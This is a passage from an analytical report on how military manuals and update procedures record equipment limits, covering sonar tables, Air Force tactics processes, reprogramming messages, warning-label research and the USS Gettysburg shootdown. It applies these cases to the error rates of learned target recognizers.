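|---|---|---|---|
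| Firm sand | 90% | 2 | 99% |
| Rock | 60% | 4 | 97% |
| Soft mud | 40% | 6 | 95% |

The last row could be badly wrong. If the sonar detects only 40% of mines in mud because the other 60% have sunk completely into it, six passes would find the same 40% as one, and a commander who trusted the table would send ships through a channel that still held most of its mines. Readers can't tell from the detection rate alone whether more passes would find more mines, so the text beside the table has to explain why the rate is low. The same problem arises with a recognizer that misses launchers under netting, since a second look from the same angle may well fail too.

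*Mine Warfare* refers readers to other volumes in its series for the characteristics of particular sonars. Detection rates for real mine-hunting sonars are presumably in restricted documents, but the method of using them is public. By 2000, planners were doing the calculation with software called the Mine Warfare Environmental Decision Aids Library (MEDAL), described in the National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000). MEDAL used historical data on the seabed, water and weather from the Naval Oceanographic Office to work out how far apart a ship's search lanes should be, how long the search would take, and the remaining risk. Once ships arrived, crews entered their own measurements, and the software gave best and worst cases for the lane spacing.

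Some of those measurements were simple, such as divers pushing an arm into the seabed to see how soft it was. Others came from sonar images, which analysts also used to estimate clutter density, or how crowded the seabed is with objects that could confuse a search. The National Research Council rated clutter density essential for mine operations in shallow water and of little use in deep water.

Clutter density gives planners some idea of how common non-targets are, which affects the share of calls that are correct. Suppose a sonar flags 90% of mines and 5% of rocks as minelike. In a channel with 10 mines and 20 rocks, it flags 9 mines and 1 rock, so 90% of its calls are correct. With the same error rates in a channel with 10 mines and 2,000 rocks, it flags 9 mines and 100 rocks, so only about 8% of its calls are correct and divers have to investigate 109 objects to find 9 mines.

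Mine forces can also reduce false calls by preparing the area. In peacetime, ships survey likely routes and archive the position of every minelike object, so that crews can later concentrate on new ones. The National Research Council reproduced two sonar images of the same area, taken four days apart, and a minelike object appears only in the second. Mine forces can also remove confusing objects from the channel, although the 1996 manual states that U.S. forces did not normally do this. An archive of positions would not work for lorries on a road, because they move.

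### What such tables depend on

Artillery firing tables work partly because they have few variables. Once the gun, shell and propelling charge are fixed, range is the main remaining variable. Mine hunting involves many more. The National Research Council listed ten kinds of oceanographic data in common use near the shore, from water depth to waves. If each had only three levels, a complete table would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rows.

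Printed manuals simplify the conditions they cover. *Mine Warfare* sorted seabed grain size into three groups, while the MEDAL software had 16 sediment categories and its developers planned 72. Software can hold a table of any size, so keeping the number of variables small matters mainly in print. But finer categories help only if someone has measured performance in each of them. MEDAL's users usually entered one of only four sediment types, because the sonar performance models included only those four.

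The user also has to know the conditions in advance. Gunners already need the range to fire, so they can look up the probable error without any extra observation. A radar officer does not know what the enemy will fire or from where, so has to plan for several possibilities. Minelayers had an even harder problem. Their planning program estimated how well a minefield would survive enemy clearance, but they had to enter the characteristics of the enemy's mine-clearing equipment, and *Mine Warfare* describes this information as "usually unavailable".

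Mine hunters fall somewhere in between. They can survey a seabed years ahead, but the water above it is less predictable. Boundaries between water masses shift over days or weeks in the open ocean and can shift hourly near the coast, according to the National Research Council. A planner who relies on historical averages may be using the wrong row of the table within hours. MEDAL's best and worst cases were a sensible response because they showed how much depended on conditions not yet measured.

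Old measurements also keep much of their value because the physics of shells and sound waves doesn't change between editions of a manual. But the equipment does change. In 1996 the Navy was planning to replace one ship's sonar, which had a single frequency for classifying objects, with one that had three frequencies and computer-aided detection. Detection rates measured with the old sonar would not carry over to the new one, even on the same seabed. Such tables stayed usable because new sonars arrived slowly enough for testers and writers to keep up. Retraining a recognizer is more like replacing the sonar than moving it to different water, and developers can retrain a recognizer far more often than a navy can replace a sonar.

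Artillery best meets the requirement for trained users, because calculating is a separate job there. Mine warfare met it less fully. *Mine Warfare* reports that the officers who planned minefields on fleet and air wing staffs had taken courses but did the planning alongside their main duties. The National Research Council warned that forces would need more advanced training as the data and models grew more complex. Users also need time. A mine-hunting staff can spend hours on lane spacing before a ship moves, while a crew looking at a vehicle labelled by a recognizer may have seconds. The crew could use a table of error rates during planning, but probably not when firing.

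Finally, an opponent may choose the conditions. A minelayer can pick the seabed, and *Mine Warfare* recommends a soft bottom, partly because buried mines are harder to find. With the invented rates above, a sonar tested equally on sand, rock and mud would detect 63% of mines on average in one pass. An enemy who put every mine in mud would reduce that to 40%. The row for mud would still be correct, as long as the mines sank no deeper than those in the tests, but a commander who relied on the average would overestimate how many mines the sonar would find.

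## Who puts a limit into a manual, and how quickly can it be changed?

Suppose a crew on an exercise notices that their recognizer keeps missing launchers under netting. In the US Air Force, a limit like this normally takes months, and can take years, to reach a tactics manual, because other people have to confirm it, agree that it matters and find a place for it in the text. The services have faster ways to tell crews about a problem, but most of these don't change the manual.

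### From a crew's report to the manual

The fullest public account of the process is Air Force Space Command's *Tactics Development Program* (2016), an instruction for units that operated satellites and military networks. The command has since become the Space Force, but its process was a version of the Air Force's general process.

The process began with a form called a tactic improvement proposal, which anyone could submit at any time. The squadron's weapons and tactics office checked that the idea was useful, that no manual or bulletin already covered it, and that the author had suggested a way to test it. The form then went up through each level of command. Once headquarters had given it a number, only the author or headquarters could withdraw it, so a commander in between could object but could not stop it.

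A proposal could cover only new ways of using existing equipment. Under the Air Force Space Command instruction, other requests went elsewhere:

| What the crew want | What they submit |
|---|---|
| A new way of using the system | Tactic improvement proposal |
| A correction to the technical manual | Technical manual change recommendation |
| A change to the files or settings that identify threats | Operational change request |
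| New hardware or software | Modification proposal |

The crew's discovery doesn't fit any of these rows well, because it is a fact about the equipment and the forms are for remedies. The instruction listed each system's capabilities and limitations among the contents of a tactics manual, so the fact belongs there, but the easiest way to get it in would be to attach it to a tactic, such as searching for netted launchers from a lower angle.

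A tactics review board met once a year, normally in October, and proposals had to arrive 30 days earlier. Its members, who were experts on the weapon systems, considered military usefulness first, then feasibility and whether the service could support the proposal for the life of the system. They could recommend a proposal for immediate use, send it for validation, pass it to a wider board if it affected aircraft, or recommend rejection. Proposals that nobody could validate, or that needed new hardware or software, were to be rejected.

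Validation could take place during an exercise already planned for other purposes, in a small trial run by tacticians and engineers, or in a formal tactics test. Planners sorted the work into jobs of up to 90 days, jobs of up to a year, and longer ones. An exercise is the cheapest of the three but a poor way to measure an error rate. If the recognizer really detects 70% of netted launchers and the exercise includes 20 of them, it will find between 10 and 18 (50% to 90%) in about 39 exercises out of 40. Such a result can suggest a weakness but is too imprecise to print as a figure in the manual.

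Once someone had validated the limit, it could appear in any of three documents:

| Document | Who approved it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flash bulletin | The author's squadron commander, then the commander of the squadron that publishes the manuals | Unofficial, for information that would soon be out of date |
| Tactics bulletin | Several levels of command, then the commander of the Air Force Warfare Center | Official update between editions |
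| Tactics manual | The director of operations at command headquarters | Typically reviewed every two years |

A "model manager", usually an expert from a unit that operated the system, was responsible for a manual's content. This officer drew on the original proposals, validation reports and lessons learned, and worked with other experts at a rewriting conference. An experienced user of the recognizer would therefore write the sentence about netting, but would probably depend on engineers for the numbers.

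Commanders could use a new tactic before the new edition came out, as soon as the board had approved it as ready or a validation report had confirmed that it worked. After publication, a unit had up to 120 days to train its instructors, if they needed it, and another 90 days to prepare to train and evaluate everyone else. A crew might therefore have no formal instruction on a limit until seven months after it appeared in print.

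Air Force Space Command had a faster version of the same process for critical needs. Headquarters had one working day to number the proposal, the lower levels had three to comment, the board had to meet within five, and its minutes were due a day after approval. These steps took two working weeks if each used its full allowance. Validation and writing came next, and under the instruction staff had to hurry both but had no deadline.

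Cargo and tanker units had a similar system under Air Mobility Command's 2020 instruction. Squadrons and groups held review boards twice a year, leading up to an annual conference. Units also had to send in a tactics report within 45 days of an exercise or deployment, covering what they had tried, what went wrong and which existing tactics were invalid. They could therefore report a limit even if nobody had thought of a remedy.

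These intervals may have changed, because both instructions rely on an Air Force-wide instruction, AFI 11-260, that is no longer current. Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC Weapons and Tactics Program* (2020) cites a manual in its place. The Department of the Air Force's *Weapons and Tactics Programs* (2023) refers airmen to a later version of that manual and Space Force units to an instruction of their own. Neither the later manual nor the Space Force instruction appears to be public. The public record also shows no successor to the Air Mobility Command instruction, but the 2020 edition may no longer be in force.

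### Tactical memoranda and multi-service manuals

The Navy can try out a tactic in a tactical memorandum before putting it in a manual. The Office of Naval Research's *Collaborative/Combined UUV Operations TACMEMO Workshop* describes a 2016 draft memorandum on underwater drones. Allied navies were buying drones for mine hunting, surveillance and anti-submarine work, and the Navy expected drones from several countries to soon be operating in the same water. The memorandum was meant to help planners keep the drones from interfering or colliding with one another.

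The draft drew on open sources and was consistent with the findings of a war game that the Navy's doctrine command sponsored in September 2015 with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It sorted the information a planner needs into six categories. The Navy then planned a workshop with allies during a 2016 exercise at a British test range in Scotland to validate the content and collect lessons from the other events there.

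A workshop can show whether planners from different navies understand a checklist and find it complete. It would be a much weaker test of a memorandum on a recognizer, because experts cannot find out through discussion how often the software mistakes lorries for launchers.

The public record does not show whether the Navy absorbed the draft into permanent doctrine, cancelled it or let it lapse. No clear public rule sets how long a memorandum can stay in use or how crews learn of its cancellation. This matters for a recognizer because a memorandum could easily outlast the software that units evaluated.

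Released Navy warfare publications commonly include instructions near the front for proposing changes, by letter if the matter is routine and by message to the responsible office if it is urgent. An urgent message reaches the office quickly, but the office still has to decide what to do with the proposal.

Manuals shared between the services change at very different rates. ALSSA (2025) had 29 such manuals, each due for review every one to five years, or sooner if something major changed. Its plan for 2026 and 2027 lists the manuals on fighter integration and air control communication in both years. A recognizer retrained every six months would go through ten versions between reviews of a manual on a five-year schedule.

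### Feedback from the Red Sea

The US Navy had to adapt much faster when Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Navy Times' *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024) reports that early in the fighting, ships sent data on each engagement to the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center in San Diego, where experts advised on matters such as how to tune the radars.

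Captain Joseph Baggett, who ran the Navy's surface warfare schools, said that getting data off a ship and to the center for feedback might once have taken 55 days and could now take 72 hours (USNI News, republished by the Australian Naval Institute, 2024). In *Navy Leaders Say Faster Training Is Key Lesson Learned from Red Sea* (2025), the commander of surface forces said data reached tactics instructors in hours or days. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reported that ships had used the analysis loop 55 times in 15 months, for both tactical and software updates.

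The destroyer USS Stockdale used analysis from San Diego to adjust its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it went into danger, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

These figures come from officers praising their own services' work at conferences, and none explained how they measured the times. The improvement is still believable because several officers described it independently and the method is simple. But the 72 hours covers moving data and getting an answer, which is a much smaller job than approving a page of doctrine.

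The public accounts don't mention any changes to the manuals. They describe briefings for the next ships to deploy, new scenarios in pre-deployment exercises and revised courses. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) also reports a search for technical fixes to Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's destroyers. Baggett said he could update the curriculum "right away" because he controlled it, whereas a manual usually needs approval from several offices. The feedback probably reached crews without going through the manuals at first. The Navy may have revised the manuals later without announcing it, since most are restricted.

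Bypassing the manual was sensible when missiles were already in the air, and it let the center tailor its advice to one ship and one threat. But much of the sharing depended on people knowing whom to ask, so a ship that nobody visited or briefed would have had only its manual. The crew of the destroyer USS Mason, for example, replayed their engagements for sailors from another destroyer in Bahrain, and their captain sent an officer to help train a carrier's crew.

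A ship can also lose contact with the shore. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, warned in the Defense One report that high-technology systems may fail when a captain most needs them, and that a good captain already knows what to do when that happens. When the network is down, a crew can use advice sent three times in nine hours only if someone has already written it into a document on board.

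### Electronic-warfare reprogramming

The military already has a system for telling crews about changes in software that identifies threats. Many aircraft carry a radar warning receiver, which picks up radio signals and compares them with stored data to identify the transmitter for the crew. If an enemy alters a radar, the receiver may stop identifying it correctly. The stored data also cover friendly and commercial transmitters, because the receiver must distinguish them from threats, much as a recognizer must distinguish lorries from launchers.

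The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) sets out how to keep the data current. Intelligence analysts notice a changed signal, or a crew report a fault after a mission. A reprogramming center then works out how the change affects each piece of equipment. With the commands concerned, it decides whether to do nothing, change tactics, change the data or software, or modify or replace the hardware. Crews and maintainers learn the result through a series of messages:

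| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| System impact | What the new threat does to the equipment, its deficiencies, and tactics to use in the meantime |
| Reprogramming impact | What the new software or data will change, and the effect of installing it or not |
| Maintenance instruction | How to load it |
| Implementation | Permission to load it |
| Unit loading | The unit's report that it has finished, due within 72 hours |

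The system impact message is the closest thing to a quick limitation notice, because crews can learn from it what their equipment does badly before anyone has fixed the problem. An invented message about the netting problem might read: "Recognizer misses about three in ten launchers under netting. Until further notice, search likely hiding places by eye." A unit may receive several such messages about one system before the new software arrives.

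In an emergency, the center works round the clock and aims to release a change within 24 hours of confirming the need. The goal for an urgent change is 72 hours, though the center and the command can negotiate a longer time. Routine changes wait for a scheduled update. Luke Air Force Base (2024) tells its units that the gap between messages can range from a few hours in an exercise to several months for a routine upgrade. Even the fastest changes may be too slow for a major war. Aronson (2023) reported that the Air Force wing responsible for reprogramming was evaluating a quicker process.

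Air Mobility Command also requires the two reprogramming centers that support its aircraft to produce and maintain system handbooks, which supplement the messages and remain in use longer. The handbooks must identify the installed software and explain it to the people who use it. Each unit's electronic combat officer keeps a list of the software on every aircraft and uses messages, test results and handbooks to keep crews informed. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, the order announcing a new block of software also gives any changes to the handbook.

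Nearly all of these procedures could apply to a recognizer. But the rules don't require the handbook to give error rates, so a center could explain what the software does without stating how often it is wrong. On paper, it would be easy to require a table of error rates.

Testing a retrained recognizer is harder than distributing it. An engineer can often correct the entry for one radar without changing the others, so the center knows fairly well what to check, whereas retraining a recognizer can change its score for every object. A center might retrain and distribute a recognizer within 24 hours, but it could hardly fly new trials over netted launchers, at dusk and in rain, in the same time. The emergency procedure already allows some of this risk, because the center sends out new threat data before checking that they work with the equipment used to load and test them.

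### Three retrainings in one edition

In this invented example, the Air Force publishes a tactics manual on 1 January 2025 and plans to replace it two years later. According to the manual, the recognizer detects 90% of launchers in the open and 70% of those under netting, and labels 20% of lorries as launchers. The manual also orders crews to check every labelled vehicle by eye before firing. All the figures are correct on the day of publication. Developers then retrain the software three times, and testers measure each version at the same threshold:

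| Version | In use from | Launchers in the open detected | Netted launchers detected | Lorries labelled launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January 2025 | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 June 2025 | 90% | 85% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 December 2025 | 90% | 85% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 July 2026 | 80% | 85% | 10% |

Version 2 was trained on pictures of netted launchers, but it now mistakes more lorries under tarpaulins for launchers. From 2 June, the manual's figures for netting and lorries are both wrong. The figure for lorries happens to be correct again in December, but by July 2026 all three figures are wrong.

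The manual would have become inaccurate even without the numbers. "The recognizer is less reliable against launchers under netting" is true of the first three versions but not the fourth, which detects netted launchers more often than those in the open. Only the order to check each vehicle by eye still applies, because it states what crews must do and does not describe the software.

Suppose a crew in June 2025 plan to search a road that has 10 launchers in the open and 100 lorries, and they need two minutes to check each labelled vehicle. From the manual, they expect 9 launchers and 20 lorries to be labelled, which would take 58 minutes to check. But Version 2 labels 30 lorries, so they would need 78 minutes. If they had fuel for only an hour, they would have to leave nine vehicles unchecked.

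The crew report the problem on 16 June. On the 2016 Space Command schedule, an ordinary proposal would wait for the October review board. If the board met on 15 October and validation took 90 days, the result would be ready on 13 January 2026, six weeks after version 3 had brought the rate back to 20%. A bulletin issued then, giving the rate as 30%, would replace a correct figure with a wrong one. A flash bulletin could have reached crews while the problem still existed, but it would have had to specify version 2 and expire when that version was replaced.

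A reader could not learn any of this from a manual that gives only the percentages. If the manual also gives the version and the date of the tests, the crew can compare that version with the one on the aircraft's display or on the unit's list. From a mismatch they can tell that the figures may be out of date, but not which ones have changed or in which direction. In December they would therefore doubt the figure for lorries even though it is correct.

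Pilots need a notice with each version, which could be as short as this: "Version 2 replaces version 1. Netted launchers detected: 85%, was 70%. Lorries labelled as launchers: 30%, was 20%. Launchers in the open: no change." The notice would also have to apply to particular aircraft, because under the reprogramming rules commanders decide which software to load, and aircraft used for training may get it later than those assigned to combat. On 3 June, the same page of the manual could be correct for only some aircraft, and a pilot who flew with both versions that day would need both sets of figures.

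The notice also depends on someone testing version 2 against netted launchers and covered lorries before its release. If the software is released first, the correct entry beside each condition is "not yet tested", and the old percentages should be withdrawn the same day.

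## Do crews read, remember and act on written warnings?

A notice about a new software version helps only if crews read it, remember it and act on it. Psychologists have tested how people respond to written warnings, often on students and consumers, who may see a warning once on a bottle or a screen. Military crews study their manuals, take tests on them and see the same warnings for years, so those results only partly apply to them.

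Researchers have pooled the results of many of these experiments in meta-analyses. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) drew on 243 measured effects from 66 articles. Grummon and colleagues combined 23 experiments on sugary drinks, with more than 16,000 participants, and found that warning labels could deter people from drinking them. Deterring someone from having a drink is very different from getting a crew to check a lorry. Experiments that vary one feature of a warning at a time are more useful to a manual writer.

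### Signal words, placement and effort

The American psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues began testing such features in the 1980s. In this field's studies, people usually rate "danger" as the strongest signal word, but they see little difference between "warning" and "caution". In a US military manual, "warning" can mark a risk of death, while "caution" can mark a risk of damaging a pump. Crews learn the definitions in training, so they should distinguish the two words better than shoppers do. Even so, a writer can't count on a hurried reader to judge from the label alone how bad the harm is.

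Wogalter and colleagues also measured whether people complied with warnings. Their volunteers followed written instructions for a chemistry task, including a warning to wear a mask and gloves. More of them complied when the warning came before the instructions than when it came after, which supports the military rule of putting a warning ahead of the dangerous step. Fewer complied when they had to fetch the mask and gloves from somewhere else. Volunteers also tended to copy another person in the room, who secretly worked for the experimenters and either obeyed or ignored the warning.

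The results on effort and copying suggest that crews may not follow a warning about a recognizer. Checking a labelled vehicle by eye takes far more effort than fetching a mask, so crews may be least likely to do it when they are short of fuel or under fire, however well the warning is worded. A new pilot who sees an experienced one fire on the label alone may well copy that instead of following the manual.

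### Wording and appearance

Making a warning more specific seems to help, but only slightly. *Informing drinkers* randomly assigned nearly 1,900 people to see different alcohol warnings. People found specific warnings more believable than general ones and felt less reactance, which is resentment at being told what to do. But whether the wording was specific or general accounted for only about 0.9% of the variation in how believable people found the warnings. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the specific warning would find it more believable roughly 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

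Severe language has mixed effects. The review *Nature and Potential Impact of Alcohol Health Warning Labels* describes a 2018 experiment by Sillero-Rejon and colleagues that compared moderately and highly severe warnings. The highly severe ones made people more motivated to drink less, but also increased reactance and avoidance of the warning. They didn't change visual attention or how susceptible people felt to the health risks. The susceptibility result is important for recognizer warnings because crews need to know how likely an error is. Changing "may mislabel lorries" to "can cause the death of civilians" might alarm readers without improving their estimate of the error rate.

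*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* summarizes research which found that moderate fear persuades people most, and that it matters more to emphasize that the recommended precaution works. A warning about netted launchers should therefore include a search method that reveals them, if testers have found one.

Military writers often phrase warnings as commands. Earlier studies summarized in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* suggest that commands can change behaviour more than plain information does in some contexts, though older adults are more likely to react badly to the tone. Crews are used to orders, so the tone is presumably less of a problem for them.

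The appearance of a warning can matter as much as its content. *When information security depends on font size* tested computer users with warnings that varied in visual prominence and in the level of threat described. Both affected whether users protected themselves, and changing both together altered the behaviour of up to about a third of users. Describing a high threat instead of a low one increased the rate at which users declined the risky option by 21% when the warning was very prominent and by 17% when it was less prominent, a difference that could be due to chance.

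A box around a limitation therefore influences readers independently of how serious the limitation is. If a manual puts a minor limit in a box and a table of recognizer errors in ordinary text, readers may worry about the minor limit instead of the errors, even though the manual describes both accurately.

### Repeated warnings

People also respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *When information security depends on font size* cites a study that found changing a warning's appearance can reduce this effect. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* cites a review of spoken warnings that recommends using them sparingly, because users otherwise get annoyed and ignore them, especially after false alarms.

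Crews could come to ignore even a single warning about a recognizer in this way. Suppose 95% of the vehicles a recognizer labels as launchers on a certain road are launchers, the rest are lorries, and the manual orders the crew to check every one. The crew will confirm 19 launchers for each lorry they find. Each confirmation gives them another reason to think the check is a waste of time, even though the warning is correct.

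According to UNC Lineberger, a cancer center, researchers who analysed studies of e-cigarette warnings recommend rotating several warnings, since vaping can cause more than one kind of harm. An electronic manual could go further and show a crew only the limits that apply to that day's weather, target and software version. The crew would have less to read, and the text would change from one mission to the next.

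Trained crews may not respond like the people in these experiments. Training should help them understand a warning, but years of repetition may make them notice it less. They also work in teams, under orders, and sometimes under attack. To measure their response directly, researchers could run a simulator trial in which half the crews get a page with the netting limit in a box and the other half get the same limit in ordinary text, then count how many crews in each group search the netted positions.

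### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two of the Navy's own F/A-18F Super Hornets as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The trained crew members who shot down the jet did not know about an equipment fault that others on the ship had repeatedly recorded.

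The Navy released its investigation a year later, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives a short summary. The report is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times, and many of its conclusions are redacted, so most of the public detail comes from journalists and analysts who quote the released parts.

Gettysburg had several ways to identify friendly aircraft. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system relied on coded radio replies from the aircraft. Link 16, a data network, carried each aircraft's own report of its position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability shared radar data between ships and aircraft. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, writes that all three systems had known problems when the ship deployed. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment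 the Navy found "significant degradation" in the systems that let the ship work with others.

The faults continued for weeks. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day. In the last five hours there were five failures, each followed by a reset, and nobody reported them up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members who described several kinds of intermittent failure, including out-of-date IFF information on the display. Link 16 also failed repeatedly and was down for about three hours that evening.

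Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence but had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg's crew also took no part in planning that night's air strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. Shukla reports that they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

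The Houthis responded to the strike with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The carrier group fought these off for several hours, and the jets that Gettysburg later fired on were among the last to return. As the jets approached, a new shift took over in Gettysburg's combat information center, where the crew directs the ship's weapons. The new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

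Other sources of information were also weak. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty. The crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. When the two jets appeared as unknown contacts, the team took them for cruise missiles, and the ship fired at both within about three minutes of detecting them. One of the first signs of the mistake was a radio call, "Stop shooting at us." The officer overseeing the battle for the strike group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports.

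Knowing about the IFF fault should have changed what "unknown" meant to the operators. In an invented example, ten friendly jets and one cruise missile approach a ship. If IFF works and identifies 99% of friendly jets, an average of 0.1 jets will appear as unknown, along with the missile. An unknown contact is then a missile with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%.

If IFF is down, all ten jets appear as unknown, and the probability falls to

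1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%.

The contact would look the same on the screen in both cases. An operator who wrongly believed that IFF was working would be confident that the contact was a missile when it was probably a friendly jet.

The investigators blamed more than this one gap in knowledge. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators also judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy's summary attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but lists the IFF malfunction among the causes.

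These accounts are compatible if "mechanical" excludes software. A Navy official told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had worked to fix the software. Another official said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. So equipment, training and judgment all seem to have contributed, but the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

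### Where the knowledge stopped

At least some of Gettysburg's crew knew about the IFF problem, because they had recorded it many times, but the information did not reach the strike group's commanders or the next shift. According to Air Force Times, investigators found an "expectation and false belief" on the ship that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

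The strike group's written standing orders required every US ship to have fully working IFF, and Shukla considers the failure to report the resets a direct violation. But he also quotes a Navy reference publication that defines a reportable fault, or "casualty", partly as one the crew cannot correct within 48 hours. Someone applying this definition to each IFF failure separately could conclude that a reset had fixed it and there was nothing to report, even if IFF failed eleven times a day. The public accounts do not show whether anyone on Gettysburg reasoned this way. A recognizer's errors could easily go unreported under a rule like this, because each mislabelled lorry would seem minor and only the error rate would show the problem.

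Engineers ashore may have known more than the ship's crew. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Navy delivered Gettysburg's combat software with known faults and did not tell the crew. He said three kinds of message could get stuck in the system: IFF replies, aircraft's reports of their own positions, and reports from the electronic-warfare operators. One operator had identified the jet from its radar emissions, but he sent the report by pressing a button instead of speaking, and it never got through.

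If Eyer is right, a short notice to the ship could have made a difference. An invented example is "Electronic-warfare reports may not reach the display. Repeat them by voice." But Eyer wrote in February 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. The official summary does not confirm that anyone withheld a list of faults. Eyer also points out that every software release has some faults, most of them trivial, and that operators would not necessarily understand the obscure ones. Crews sent the complete list could overlook the three that mattered, which is the problem of over-warning again.

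The Army had a similar problem before the 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns. Exercises and tests had already shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified, according to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

The Gettysburg case is weaker evidence about manuals. The public accounts do not show whether any manual described the IFF fault, or whether the crew had read it. Even with a perfect manual, the crew might have made the same mistake if nobody told them the fault was present that night. The case also did not involve a learned recognizer. IFF depends on a coded reply, and the reported faults were in receiving and displaying information, whereas a recognizer can label a lorry as a launcher even when it is working as its developers intended.

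### Training and handovers

A naval officer might object that documents are irrelevant because crews learn about limitations from training and from the people they relieve. The Gettysburg investigation offers considerable support for this objection. The official summary begins with training, and after the shootdown the Navy started 15 initiatives across its combat training organization. Nobody looks up a limitation in a manual during the minute or two between detecting a missile and firing at it. The incoming operators might have hesitated if the outgoing shift had told them not to trust IFF.

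But they apparently did not hear it from the outgoing shift, or did not take it in, and that is the weakness of relying on conversation. Suppose a ship changes shifts twice a day, and each outgoing shift has a 95% chance of passing on an unwritten fact, provided it knows the fact itself. After a week, or 14 handovers, the chance that the current shift knows it is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%.

Now suppose the fact is on a status sheet and each new shift has a 95% chance of reading it. After a week the chance is still 95%, because a shift that misses it does not stop the next one from reading it. The real odds on Gettysburg were more complicated, because the fault kept recurring and each shift had a chance to discover it again.

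A sheet works only if people keep it current and read it. The watch officer's written log on Gettysburg did not prevent the loss of the jet. A better record for the incoming shift would have been one line at the top of a handover checklist, saying that IFF had failed five times in five hours and that a missing reply should not count as evidence of a missile. The outgoing shift could read it aloud, and the incoming officer could sign for it. This would combine a document with a conversation, which seems more reliable than either alone.

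Instructors need written material too. Even the Navy's quick briefings during the Red Sea fighting depended on analysts who had first worked out the lessons. Before an instructor can teach crews that a recognizer misses launchers under netting, testers must measure this and tell the instructor.

Crews are also less able to discover a recognizer's limits. On Gettysburg, operators could see IFF failing and reset it. If a recognizer labels 20% of lorries as launchers, a crew has about a one in three chance of passing five lorries without a false call. They could then honestly tell the next crew that the software was working well.

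## How do the limits of a learned recognizer differ from those of older equipment?

A crew who pass five lorries without a false call have learned almost nothing about their recognizer, so they depend on figures from other people's tests. Suppose testers have measured the launcher recognizer in four sets of conditions, using one version of the software and one threshold. In an oblique view the sensor looks from well off to one side, and in a steep view it looks from nearly overhead. The results in this example table are invented:

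| Conditions | Detection rate | False-call rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, oblique view | 92% | 2% |
| Clear ground, steep view | 85% | 4% |
| Snow, oblique view | 70% | 10% |
| Snow, steep view | 35% | 25% |

A statement of a learned recognizer's limits looks much like the older tables for shells and sonars, but it is harder to fill in, goes out of date sooner and leaves out more.

### Conditions in combination

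On clear ground, a steep view lowers the detection rate by 7 points, from 92% to 85%. Snow alone lowers it by 22 points. A reader who added the two losses would expect a rate of 63% in snow from a steep angle, but the table gives 35%. A manual that covered snow and steep angles in separate paragraphs could describe each correctly and still leave a crew badly overconfident when the two occurred together.

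Tests of real recognizers also show that some changes in conditions reduce accuracy far more than others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, used a drone to collect radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Ten recognizers then had to identify the vehicle type, which a random guess would get right 2.5% of the time. The best scored 96.4% when the training and test images came from the same mix of places and angles. After training on sandy and bare ground, the ten scored between 12.9% and 33.6% in city, factory and woodland scenes. After training on images taken with the radar looking down at 15°, they scored between 8.1% and 21.3% on images taken at 60°. Changing the radar frequency reduced accuracy much less, and the best recognizer still scored 89.2%.

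Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used the same images to study the effect of angle more closely, with one type of network and a fixed amount of training data. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. But accuracy also varied between gaps of the same size. A network trained at 30° was 71% accurate at 45°, while one trained at 45° was 42% accurate at 60°. A manual writer therefore can't describe the effect as a fixed loss of accuracy per degree.

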